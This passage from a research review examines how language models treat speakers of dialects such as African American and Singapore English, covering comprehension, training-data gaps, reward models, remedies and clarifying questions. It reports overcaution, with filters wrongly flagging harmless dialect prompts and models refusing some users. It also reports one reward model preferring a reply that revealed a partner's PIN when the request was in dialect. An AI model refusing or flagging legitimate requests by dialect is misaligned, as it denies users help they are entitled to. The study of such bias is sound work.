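
Speakers of all eight varieties rated the replies as more condescending, especially speakers of Jamaican and Singapore English. The gap in condescension was larger than the gap in understanding, so poor comprehension was probably not the only problem. AAE was an exception on stereotyping, where replies to it were no worse than replies to the standard varieties.

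The higher rating for respect seems to contradict the other results. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that people may find replies in a standard variety more respectful. A reply can also be both polite and condescending, as when a shop assistant slowly and courteously explains something the customer already knows.

These percentages can't isolate the effect of dialect. The standard messages came from Reddit, the AAE ones from Twitter, the Singapore ones from text messages and many of the others from personal letters. Each variety also had its own raters, who may have used the scales differently. The study is more realistic because it used messages people had actually written, but it can't show how the same message would have fared in another variety.

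The researchers also asked both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate the writer's style. Across all ten varieties, GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher for understanding than GPT-3.5's but 18% worse for stereotyping. One Singaporean called the exaggerated Singlish in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". Copying the user's dialect is evidently not a reliable way to show respect. The researchers didn't test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so their results are weak evidence about its ordinary replies.

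### From a low opinion to an uncharitable reading

A person can think a customer is uneducated and still understand the question as the customer meant it. Similarly, a model that associates nonstandard English with less education treats the writer uncharitably only if that association changes how it interprets the request or responds to it.

The noisy-channel account suggests that models could read nonstandard English less charitably because their beliefs about the writer affect the prior. If a tenant writes that the landlord "be shutting off the heat", a model that associates AAE with unpaid bills will give more weight to the possibility that the tenant owes rent, and may answer as if that were the cause. In Törnberg's study, models called AAE speakers financially responsible about 6 percentage points less often. If the model's estimated probability that the tenant owes rent rose by a similar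 amount, say from 20% to 26%, the best reply would probably stay the same. The best reply could change if the shift were larger or the request had two almost equally likely meanings.

Törnberg's question about credibility comes closest to this problem, since a model that treats the tenant's account as doubtful may question it instead of helping. Zhou, Wan and colleagues found simpler explanations in answers to AAE questions, which also hints at less charitable treatment because a model may simplify an answer when it underestimates the reader. But a simpler explanation can also be better, and neither study measured whether users got less useful help.

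None of these studies compares how a model judges a writer with how it answers that writer's requests. Results from Gemma 3 12B are weak evidence that bias in one may not carry over to the other. The model showed bias against writers of German dialects in Bui and colleagues' tests, but AAE wording hardly changed how often it completed Haq and Saldías's task. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different languages.

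### Refusals and blocked requests

Refusals are the closest available evidence of suspicion, since a model may refuse because it assumes that the user means harm. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that Claude 3 Opus refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on certain topics. These included nuclear power, weapons and drugs, which suggests suspicion of a bad motive. They also included anatomy and women's health, where the model may instead have made assumptions about what the user would find acceptable. In both cases, it was responding to a biography of the user rather than to the user's English.

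Few studies report refusals by dialect, and AAE made little difference in those that do. Törnberg found no sign that refusals depended on dialect, and Gemma's results were similar for the AAE and Standard English instructions. However, Törnberg's prompts asked models to rate people, and declining to say whether a stranger uses drugs may be the right response. Refusals of those prompts don't show how often a model refuses when an AAE speaker asks for help.

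The gaps are much larger in some of the separate filters that check prompts before an image generator acts on them. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested such filters on prompts translated into several dialects. The table shows how often one filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged harmless prompts.

| Variety | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard English | 15.6% |
| Indian English | 15.7% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% |
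| African American English | 32.4% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% |

One filter flagged innocent requests in AAE about twice as often as those in Standard English, and flagged those in Jamaican English about half as often as those in Standard English. Another filter, OMod, detected less of the harmful content in dialect than in Standard English. Each filter seems to react to particular words and forms, and the results show no uniform bias against dialect.

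*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that when a filter has learned to associate harm with certain wording, it will both flag friendly banter that contains that wording and miss threats without it. On this view, the filter misclassifies the request without assessing the writer, though the user still gets treated as someone with bad intentions. Making the filter less sensitive would spare some dialect speakers a false accusation but let through more of the abuse aimed at them.

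## Where in training do dialect gaps arise, and what narrows them?

Models handle dialect worse because of problems at several stages of training. Dialect is rare in the text they learn from, they predict it less accurately, and the reward models that guide later training score it less reliably. After training, models answer almost everyone in Standard English. Several remedies narrow the gaps researchers have measured, but most of those measurements concern how a model replies, and a model can reply in a user's dialect without understanding the request any better.

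### Little dialect to learn from

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of pretraining text for AAE, using a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AAE. Excluding one collection chosen for its educational content, AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of each collection's documents.

Even these figures are probably too high. Three native AAE speakers read a sample of the flagged documents from one collection, C4, and found recognizable AAE features in fewer than half of them, regardless of the program's confidence. The program often mistook lists of search terms and rappers' names for AAE. In the filtered version of C4, the readers thought 51% of the texts that did contain AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were company posts on social media ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). About 12% of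 the flagged documents shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. In this training text, AAE probably appears more often in songs and advertising than in requests for help.

Developers also run automatic filters over such collections to remove poor or offensive text. Of 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested on web pages, 13 were more likely to remove AAE than Standard English. However, 11 of them rated transcripts of ordinary AAE conversation above tweets and lyrics. Few such transcripts are online, so looser filters would mainly let in more tweets and lyrics. Developers who want everyday AAE would have to collect it separately.

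Preference-tuning data also contains little dialect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran detectors for AAE and Singapore English on the prompts in two open preference datasets. The detectors flagged 0.81% of the prompts used for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% of those used for Tülu-3. When experts checked 13 AAE detections in a separate collection of real chatbot requests, they confirmed only three. The detectors also don't cover some common dialect features, including a missing "is", so the true share is uncertain but evidently small.

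### Harder to predict

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual spelling breaks into several, so "building" may be one token and "buildin'" three. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that AAE tweets took 0.07 more tokens per word than Standard English versions of the same tweets.

To test whether this leads to wrong answers, Yang took the reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten for Lin and colleagues and fed them to nine small models one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way a model splits up words when it reads a request can't be the main cause. The splitting could still have affected what the models learned during training, when they read ordinary tokens.

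Even before fine-tuning, the models also predicted the text of the AAE problems less well. On average, they gave a token in the AAE versions only about 57% of the probability they gave one in the Standard English versions. Memorization may explain part of this gap, because the originals come from well-known public tests that may have been in the pretraining data, while the AAE versions were new.

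Yang then looked at what a model would learn from each version. During pretraining, each text shifts the model's parameters in some direction. The shifts from two versions of the same problem had a similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction. Two unrelated problems in Standard English scored 0.57. Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text. But deleting 15% of the characters from a Standard English problem gave almost the same result as rewriting it in AAE (0.36), so the measure seems to respond mainly to how the text looks. The unrelated problems also came from one benchmark and may share a lot of phrasing. The result does suggest that what a model learns from a Standard English sentence may not carry over automatically to the same sentence in AAE.

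AAE lowered answer accuracy by 3.1 points, while scrambled characters and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. Yang also ran a revised version of the problems on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and every model family and size still did worse in AAE.

### What reward models reward

A reward model that misjudges dialect could cause the same fault in every chat model trained with it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 reward models gave the better of two replies a higher score on each of 1,843 prompts. It then repeated the test after using rules to convert the prompts and both replies into African American English (AAE).

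All 17 reward models were less accurate on African American English (AAE) than on Standard English, by 1 to 7 points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal higher than a reply that gave a PIN. When the prompt was in AAE ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"), it scored the reply with the PIN higher.

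Because the replies changed along with the prompts, we can't tell how much of the drop came from difficulty understanding the user's request. In practice, reward models mostly compare replies in Standard English, because chat models seldom write anything else.

Mire and colleagues also checked whether reward models give AAE text lower scores in general. All 17 did so on the converted replies, mostly by a wide margin. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored Standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The human-written texts were mainly tweets, which the models scored without a prompt, and neither test is close to ordinary use. The claim that reward models penalize AAE is therefore well supported only for text that a program wrote.

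The evidence about replies is more consistent, though it comes from the same converted text. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models scored a Standard English reply higher than an AAE reply with the same content. Training with these scores would push a chat model towards answering AAE speakers in Standard English.

Yang kept the answer fixed and changed only the dialect of the question. Across ten reward models, scores were slightly higher for Standard English on programming problems and slightly higher for AAE on logic and planning problems. Such shifts probably matter little, because preference tuning compares replies to the same request, and a shift shared by all the replies doesn't change which one scores highest. The user's dialect would do harm if it changed which reply scored highest. Mire and colleagues' test comes closer to measuring that, but its results also reflect the effect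 of rewriting the replies.

### Standard replies for everyone, with an uneven push underneath

Kou and colleagues followed ten open models through every released stage of training. They wrote 287 requests and put each into several varieties of English. One AAE request mentions "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", where the Standard English version has "keeps".

They first measured how far replies move towards the user's variety. Leaving out anything the reply copied from the request, they worked out how often a variety's features appear and calculated

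convergence = (features in replies to dialect requests − features in replies to standard requests) / (features in dialect requests − features in standard requests)

A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests did, and 0 means they don't differ at all. The table follows OLMo-2-7B and is best read down each column, because the researchers counted some features differently from others.

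| Stage | British spelling | Informal style | AAE | Singapore English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.174 | 0.413 | 0.017 | 0.055 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| After preference tuning | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Preference tuning made all ten models match users' informal style less, and nine of them match British spelling less. OLMo-2-7B had hardly mirrored AAE, and it lost that slight mirroring before preference tuning began. The finished model could still write in AAE when told to, using AAE features at 57% of the rate found in people's writing. Training does not have to end this way for every variety. Five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost never used AAE when replying to it, but they noticeably used Nigerian Pidgin when replying to Pidgin.

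Replies that look equally standard can hide a difference in what training encouraged. To find it, Kou and colleagues took two replies with the same content, one matching the user's variety ("your sister, who keep dragging you") and one standard ("who keeps dragging you"). For each, they calculated how much a stage of training had changed its probability:

r(request, reply) = [log P_after(reply | request) − log P_before(reply | request)] / number of tokens in the reply

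The "matching bonus" compares these changes for a dialect speaker and a Standard English speaker:

bonus = [r(dialect request, matching reply) − r(dialect request, standard reply)] − [r(standard request, matching reply) − r(standard request, standard reply)]

The second bracket removes any shift for or against dialect wording that occurs regardless of who is asking. Suppose training lowers the "keep" reply relative to the "keeps" reply by 0.05 per token when the user writes AAE, and by 0.03 when the user writes Standard English. The bonus is −0.05 + 0.03 = −0.02, so training has specifically discouraged matching an AAE speaker's dialect.

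The bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten models, while the bonus for British spelling was clearly negative in only one. In all ten, preference tuning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singapore English, after adjustment for each reply's length and how likely it was before tuning. The advantage averaged 0.020 per token, which compounds to a factor of about seven over a 100-token reply.

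The researchers chose this analysis after registering their plans. The registered analysis pointed the same way in nine models but was statistically clear in only two. The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary. As Kou and colleagues also point out, training may favour "organise" over "who keep" because "organise" is a small change to a word while "who keep" breaks a rule of standard grammar, regardless of the prestige of the people who write them. The measure concerns replies, so it can't confirm Ryan and colleagues' suggestion that alignment widened a gap in understanding.

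### Which features trigger correction

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* examines which features of African American English (AAE) might explain six models' preference for Standard English continuations. The researchers grouped AAE tweets by dialect feature and compared the strength of this preference across the groups. In all six models, it was strongest for tweets with clause-level patterns, especially negative concord such as "ain't nobody". It was weaker for tweets with habitual "be" and similar markers. Since the groups contained different tweets, other wording may have contributed to these differences.

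Models also rarely use negative concord when they write. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), people in recorded interviews used it 515 times per 10,000 sentences, while GPT-4o used it 23 times.

The dialect features that models are most likely to standardize are not necessarily the ones where the change does the most harm. Changing "can't nobody tell you" to "nobody can tell you" replaces the writer's voice but keeps the meaning, whereas changing "she be drunk" to "she is drunk" alters the meaning, even if models are less likely to make that change. A remedy that only reduces the overall preference for Standard English could therefore leave the more harmful mistakes in place.

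The study's own remedy is activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs without changing its parameters. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers gave a model 7,000 matched pairs of opening words in AAE and Standard English, subtracted the Standard English numbers from the AAE numbers, and averaged the differences to get a direction, v, that points from Standard English towards AAE.

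Next they looked for the layers that mattered. They blurred the AAE words with random noise, restored the original numbers at one layer at a time, and noted where this did most to revive the preference for an AAE continuation. They kept the best four layers. When the model is in use, each of these layers changes its numbers h to

h′ = h + βwv

where w gives more weight to the layers that mattered most and β sets the overall strength.

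After an AAE opening, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 39% of the time without steering and 58% with it. Across the six models, steering raised this rate by 18 to 24 points, compared with 6 to 12 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. Choices after Standard English openings changed by at most three points. In a blind comparison, three native AAE speakers judged the steered text the better dialect match in 73% of cases and the unsteered text in 10%, though all three belonged to the research team.

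Only the sentiment test bears on comprehension. With steering, Phi-4 gave 86% of tweets the same label in both varieties, up from 74%. This improved consistency but not necessarily accuracy, because matching labels can both be wrong.

### Translating the request first

A developer can also change the request instead of the model. Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, gave one language model two roles. The "dialect agent" reads a short description of the user's dialect and translates the question into Standard English. The "privacy agent" answers the translated question from a passage of a company's privacy policy. The dialect agent then compares the answer with the user's original words and can send it back for revision up to twice.

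The researchers used the rule-based program Multi-VALUE to convert the questions into five dialects. The table shows scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one of their two datasets. The last column gives the largest gap between any two varieties, including Standard English.

| Model and method | Standard English | Rural AAE | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | 0.394 | 0.344 | 0.093 |
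| GPT-4o-mini, prompt with examples | 0.605 | 0.573 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4o-mini, two agents | 0.601 | 0.588 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 0.469 | 0.349 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1, prompt with examples | 0.546 | 0.463 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1, two agents | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.029 |

Most of the improvement over a plain prompt is unrelated to dialect. GPT-4o-mini's score on Standard English questions rose by 0.207 with the agents, and adding worked examples to the prompt did just as well. But the agents narrowed the gap between varieties much more than the examples did, so they seem to help with dialect too.

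It is hard to say how much of this would hold in ordinary use. The dialect agent was given the name of the dialect, while a chatbot would have to identify it. A program also generated the dialect text by applying rules to Standard English, so the translation may have done little more than undo those rules.

Translation can also remove information needed to interpret a message. Suppose a customer writes to a delivery company's chatbot, "I be at the office. Can y'all leave my packages next door?" In AAE, the first sentence means that the customer is usually at the office, so this is probably a standing instruction. A translator might write "I am at the office. Can you leave my packages next door?", which looks like a request about today. The chatbot that receives this translation sets the instruction for one day and has little reason to ask whether the customer meant every delivery.

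*Say It Another Way* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to convert Standard English into AAE without changing the meaning. The instructions give "I be at the office" as the AAE for "I am at the office", even though they also explain that "be" marks habitual actions. A test built from such pairs would mark a model as correct for ignoring the difference between being at the office habitually and being there now.

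Klisura and colleagues' final check could catch the error, because the dialect agent is given the customer's own words again. But the same model does both the translating and the checking, so if it missed the habitual meaning the first time, it will probably miss it again.

### Training on dialect

*DialectLLM* takes the opposite approach and teaches the model more dialect. Its researchers had language models write conversations in American English and convert them into eight other national varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Irish English, under rules that native speakers had checked. These speakers also judged which features a chatbot should use itself, and rejected up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database, depending on the variety. The training conversations therefore come in separate versions, one with the features people write and one with the features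 a model should produce.

What a user means can depend on their variety of English. In the paper's example, "Please purchase red pants size medium," an American is asking for trousers and a British person for underwear. It's impossible to tell which from the sentence alone, but the spelling and vocabulary of earlier messages might help.

After training on these conversations, Qwen3-8B identified the dialect of real texts 58.3% of the time, up from 38.9%. That could help with the red pants if the model then uses the dialect it has identified. The tests covered whether models could name a dialect and pick a suitable reply, but not whether they bought the right garment.

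Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, started earlier in training, by continuing the pretraining of three small models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English. They then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. The later training was general in one set of experiments and targeted Australian, Indian or Northern British English in another.

The next table shows average scores in the general version before any adaptation and after fine-tuning. The dialect test uses AAE versions of a set of standard language tasks, although AAE wasn't one of the three target varieties.

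| Model | Standard tasks, before | Standard tasks, after | AAE tasks, before | AAE tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The gap narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen clearly got better at AAE. Llama's gap shrank mostly because it got worse at Standard English, and Gemma got worse at both. A developer who looked only at the gap would count all three as successes. Results were also mixed on labelling the sentiment of Australian, Indian and British texts, where Qwen gained about four points and the others lost two or three.

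Preference tuning then had little effect on most of these scores but visibly changed how the models wrote. Painter and colleagues call this a gap between robustness (coping with dialect in a request) and generation (producing it in a reply). When training targeted one variety, people and language models recognized the replies as more dialectal. However, the method that pushed hardest for a high score from an automatic dialect detector produced the fewest recognizable dialect markers, so a high score evidently doesn't always mean that a speaker would recognize the dialect.

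### Understanding a variety and replying in it

The four remedies work at different points, and researchers have judged them by different tests.

| Remedy | What it changes | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (Klisura and colleagues) | The request | Correct answers about privacy policies |
| Dialect conversations (*DialectLLM*) | The model, through fine-tuning | Naming the dialect and choosing a suitable reply |
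| Adaptation to varieties (Painter and colleagues) | The model, from pretraining onwards | Language tasks such as judging sentiment, and how dialectal the replies were |
| Steering (*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*) | Internal activity during use | Preferred continuations and agreement between sentiment labels |

Only the translation study scored answers to users' questions, and its questions came from a program. The other studies mostly show that a model can recognize a variety, write it, or treat two versions of a text alike. Skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at another. Of the three chat setups De Timmerman and colleagues tested, the best at detecting AAE features also wrote the fewest of them.

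Kou and colleagues' remedy shows how hard it is to teach good dialect replies, even when training targets them directly. Their "calibrated accommodation pairs" are preference data that reward a reply for using about as much dialect as the user did. For a dialect speaker, a matching reply ranks above both a standard reply and one with dialect features in every sentence, while the standard reply ranks highest for a Standard English speaker.

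On the small model OLMo-2-1B, this raised convergence from near zero to 0.18, measured on features left out of the training. It did not add dialect to replies for Standard English users, whereas simpler pairs that always rewarded dialect did. But the method failed three of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. Replies to AAE speakers contained only about a sixth as much dialect as their requests, and some dialect remained even when users asked for Standard English. On the larger Qwen3-8B, convergence rose by only 0.017.

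Many users may not want such replies. Besides the *DialectLLM* annotators' objections, Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less desirable than one that used Standard English. A model that understands "I be at the office" correctly and answers in plain Standard English would serve these users well but score close to zero on convergence.

*Lost in the Request* (2026) tested AI agents that search a user's email and act on what they find. Dialect wording lowered their performance on all three benchmarks, even when the agent had retrieved the right messages. The researchers deliberately tested a worst case, using as many dialect features as their rules allowed. The results still suggest that better search alone won't close the gap. A stronger model may not close it either, since the model with the best scores on ordinary requests was also affected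 in the most conditions.

Translation has risks, but unlike the other three remedies, it makes the system write down its interpretation of what the user meant. A speaker of the dialect can then read "I am at the office" and see that it is wrong.

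## Would more questions help or burden these users?

No published study seems to have measured whether clarifying questions help dialect speakers or second-language writers more or less than they help other users. A few studies allow a rough comparison of how often chatbots ask such questions. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from voice assistants, interviews and human conversation. It suggests that these users would mind a short question about one missing fact much less than a request to rephrase everything.

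### Who gets asked now

The closest comparison of how often an assistant asks clarifying questions is Harvey and colleagues' audit of Amazon's shopping assistant. The assistant gave more "unsure" replies to prompts in Indian and Singapore English, but only some of these were clarifying questions. The researchers also cleared the chat after every prompt, so they couldn't see whether answering a question would have led to a better reply.

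One "unsure" reply from their imitation of the assistant was "It seems like there may be a couple of typos in your question." That is fair if there were typos, but a customer who had written a correct sentence in Singapore English would read it as a correction.

Dialect doesn't always lead to more questions. In Haq and Saldías's test, writing the instruction in African American English (AAE) hardly changed how often Gemma 3 12B replied with a request for the rest of the prompt or a similar stalling response.

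Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, compared ask rates by how people wrote instead of who they were. They collected 16,447 requests for advice from public records of real English-language chats. A language model scored each request on features such as specificity, and a statistical method sorted the requests into six styles. The table shows three of them.

| Style of request | Model asked for clarification | Model gave a direct answer |
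|---|---|---|
| Typical | 6.7% | 67% |
| Short and vague | 11.9% | 44% |
| Long but with little information | 8.1% | 19% |

A message like "any laptop you'd suggest? not really sure what I need" is openly vague, and models asked clarifying questions about messages in this style more often than any other. The long messages were about as underspecified, but models asked about them only slightly more often than about typical requests, and the difference could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for topic, length and model. Only 59% of the long messages contained a question mark, so some may not have been asking for anything, but the pattern was the same among those with a question mark.

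Baek and colleagues suggest that this could disadvantage people with less education or a different first language. Their data contain nothing about the writers, so they can't test this, and the effect could go either way. A learner who has to talk around a missing word may write a long message with little information and get no clarifying question, while another who writes only four words may get one.

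Zhou and colleagues scored answers to more and less fluent versions of the same requests but didn't test whether asking a clarifying question would have improved the answers. Their data would be a good starting point for testing this.

### What a question can prevent

A clarifying question can stop a misreading before it does harm, and it lets the user decide what the words meant. Users of voice assistants describe what happens when the assistant doesn't ask.

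In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), 30 African American users of voice technology kept a diary for two weeks. One reported that Siri had called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation, and said it should have read out the name first as a check. Another said the technology had conveyed the opposite of the intended message and wasted a lot of someone else's time.

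People may also blame the user for the assistant's mistakes. In *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh, nearly all multilingual, who had had bad experiences with voice assistants. One missed important meetings because Google Assistant had entered them wrongly in his calendar, and people held him responsible. Another said his family kept telling his grandmother that she was giving Siri the wrong commands. When they visited, they found that her commands were right and Siri was calling the wrong people.

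These were mostly hearing errors, which typed messages avoid. But a delivery company's chatbot that reads "I be at the office" as "I am at the office" would cause the same kind of trouble. The customer would find out about the mistake only when the second parcel went to the wrong place, and might well blame their own explanation.

Users also seem to like being asked, though this has a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Everyone then read replies the researchers had prepared, two out of every three of which broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one.

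| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The people who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, and they were more satisfied. They also checked its replies less and accepted more of the faulty ones.

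Some of that extra acceptance was deserved, because the group that answered questions got replies that matched the preferences they had given, while the other group got options chosen at random. It is more worrying that the group that answered questions accepted 60% of faulty replies when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out the fault when they had been asked about that part (23% against 37%). Even here, the part they had been asked about was sure to match their preference and the other part might not, which could have given them a separate reason to look critically at the other part.

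Only people with English as a first language could take part in the study. Someone who reads English slowly might be even more tempted to skip checking the answer, while someone used to being misunderstood might check more. Either way, a model that asks a good question, such as when the account closed, can still get the refund rules wrong, and the customer may be less likely to notice.

### What it costs to be asked

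The user has to read each question and answer it, often in the same English that made the first message hard to interpret. In *See what I'm saying?*, Wu, Rough and colleagues (2020) studied this by having 16 native English speakers and 16 native Mandarin speakers use Google Assistant on both a phone and a smart speaker. They then interviewed the participants, the Mandarin speakers in Mandarin.

The Mandarin speakers disliked having to produce a whole request again. One said that if the assistant gave the time in the wrong city, repeating the city's name should be enough. Another didn't know the word "volume" and had tried "voice" and "sound", so asking them to rephrase would mean asking for a word they didn't know.

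The Mandarin speakers also needed time to put a sentence together, and the assistant sometimes cut in before they had finished. The native speakers complained that it waited too long. Ten of the Mandarin speakers preferred the phone, where they could read the assistant's transcript and see which word was wrong, while 12 of the native speakers preferred the smart speaker. Typed chat gives users a screen and as much time as they like, so questions should be easier to deal with there than in speech. But the participants were students living in an English-speaking country, and people with weaker English would probably find any question harder.

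Some users may not reply to questions at all. In *Real Learner Data Matters* (2024), deaf and hard-of-hearing learners chatted with ChatGPT in English to decide what types of study question it should write. Seven of them answered none of its questions, and their conversations ended there. Others had trouble with words like "second" and "third". English is a second language for many people who sign, but these learners also lacked the visual support they wanted, so language may be only part of the reason.

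For AAE speakers, the burden comes less from vocabulary than from having to change how they speak. Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, studied 30 older Black adults in lower-income areas who asked a Google Home speaker questions about their health. Many of them adjusted their English to suit the device, as they had done for decades in other settings where people expected Standard English, and they found this tiring. One said that having to "figure out how to ask the question" defeated the purpose of using the device. Participants often gave up on a question when the device failed to understand it or when changing their speech took too much effort.

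In Mengesha and colleagues' study, 28 of the 30 diary keepers had changed their speech to be understood. Twenty said this bothered them, 16 found it frustrating and five felt self-conscious. The share is probably lower among Black users in general, because the researchers recruited only people who already thought that the way they spoke caused errors.

These people were responding to repeated failures, and probably few of them had ever been asked a well-made clarifying question. But "Could you rephrase that?" leaves the user to find another wording, just as "Sorry, I don't understand" does. One of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants wrote a break-up letter to her assistant, demanding to know why she had to "repeatedly bend over backwards" to be understood when her friends with "all-American" names didn't.

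These users had good reason to expect trouble. In 2020, speech-recognition systems from companies including Apple, Amazon and Google got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to research cited in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025). For *SD-QA*, Faisal, Keshava and colleagues (2021) had people from 11 regions read the same English questions aloud to Google's system. The American version got about 9% of words wrong for speakers from the southeastern United States and 14% for speakers from northern India. The Indian English version did worse with the northern Indian speakers, getting about 17% wrong.

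Speech recognition has changed a great deal since then, so these figures can't show whether the gaps have closed. They matter here mainly because they explain the habits users bring to chatbots. Someone who has learned to switch to Standard English for Siri may do the same when typing to a chatbot. The chatbot would then have little reason to ask clarifying questions, but only because the user had already done the work of rephrasing.

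### How people deal with unclear talk

Asking what someone meant is not rude in itself. In a 2015 comparison of everyday conversation in 12 languages, the linguist Mark Dingemanse and colleagues found that somebody asked a speaker to repeat or clarify something about once every minute and a half. Listeners tended to be as specific as they could. They asked "You mean the blue one?" or "Which one?" when they had caught enough, and "Huh?" when they hadn't. Specific questions show the speaker how much the listener understood and leave less to repeat.

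In 1985 the linguists Evangeline Varonis and Susan Gass reported that pairs of learners stopped to sort out meaning more often than learners talking with native speakers did. They thought this was because neither partner had much face to lose. It is hard to say whether a chatbot is more like a fellow learner or a native speaker. It won't think less of the user, but it writes flawless Standard English, which a learner may find intimidating.

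People also often don't ask about things they don't understand. In 1996 Alan Firth described business calls in which neither speaker's first language was English. In one, a buyer told a Danish cheese exporter that the cheese was "blowing". The exporter answered "I see, yes", although he evidently didn't understand. He asked what the word meant only when the buyer asked what they should do about the "blowing", and he learned that the cheese had gone off. Firth called the strategy of not asking straight away "let it pass". It resembles the rule that a question is worth asking when the answer would change what one does next.

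The Minecraft players that Madge and colleagues studied did much the same when they guessed what a phrase referred to. Many of the unclear references seemed deliberate, because a vague phrase was quicker and the partner could usually cope. So a chatbot should not query every odd phrase in a learner's message. But the exporter could come back to the point later in the call, while a chatbot's user may read one answer and leave.

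Users may also say "yes" to a chatbot's question they don't quite follow, just to keep going, as the exporter did. One of the deaf and hard-of-hearing learners typed "yes three questions", and ChatGPT took this to mean that the learner had chosen all three types of question on offer. That may have been right, but the learner could also have meant the third type, or have been agreeing that there were three. A "yes" from someone working in a second language is weak evidence that the model has understood, so it is safer to ask a question that needs a name, a date or a choice in reply.

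### Four replies to one message

Suppose again that a customer writes, "My account been closed, can I get a refund?" and the company refunds only accounts closed in the last 30 days. The chatbot could reply in at least four ways.

| Reply | Example | What the customer has to do | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to rephrase | Could you rephrase your question? | Work out what went wrong and write it again | Second-language speakers disliked redoing spoken requests |
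| Choice of two meanings | Did it close in the last 30 days, or before that? | Pick one | Tested with first-language speakers only |
| Answer that states its assumption | Yes, because your account closed in the last 30 days. | Notice if the assumption is wrong | No test with these users |
| Two short answers | Yes, if it closed in the last 30 days. No, if it closed earlier. | Find the one that applies | No test with these users |

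The request to rephrase is the worst of the four. It doesn't tell the customer what was unclear, and an AAE speaker could fairly take it as a request to write in Standard English. It also may not help, since the customer could naturally rephrase the sentence as "My account has been closed," which leaves out the date.

Questions that offer a choice have the most support. The Mandarin speakers in Wu and colleagues' study asked for lists of options when they couldn't find a word. Wenzel and Kaufman had participants write the messages they would like to get after an error. Several of these messages offered options, such as 10 in the morning or 10 at night, and some asked only about the missing piece, as in "For what time should I set the lunch reminder?" Zheng and colleagues tested two-option questions, but those questions were about preferences and did not follow a misunderstanding.

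The best length for such a question is less clear. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024) reports that specific questions and lengthy ones both improve people's experience of search, but Wenzel and Kaufman's participants wanted short ones. Longer questions give people more to read in a second language, so shorter ones seem the better choice until someone compares the two.

A question that offers a choice of meanings helps only if one of them is what the user meant. A chatbot that can't interpret "been closed" might ask, "Is your account closed now, or are you planning to close it?" The customer would have to pick a wrong answer or explain, and would see that the chatbot hadn't understood a plain sentence. It is safer to ask for the fact the answer depends on. "When did it close?" works even if the chatbot can't interpret this use of "been", provided it can tell that the refund depends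 on the date. The customer also doesn't have to explain their English.

Stating the assumption saves a turn when the guess is right. The nearest thing to evidence for this is that Wu and colleagues' Mandarin speakers valued seeing on screen what the assistant had heard, because it showed them where the problem was. One of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants wrote a version of this approach, in which "I might have misheard you" is followed by the closest responses. A hurried reader, or one with limited English, may see "Yes" and stop before reaching the condition. Putting the condition first would help, as in "If your account closed in the last 30 days, yes."

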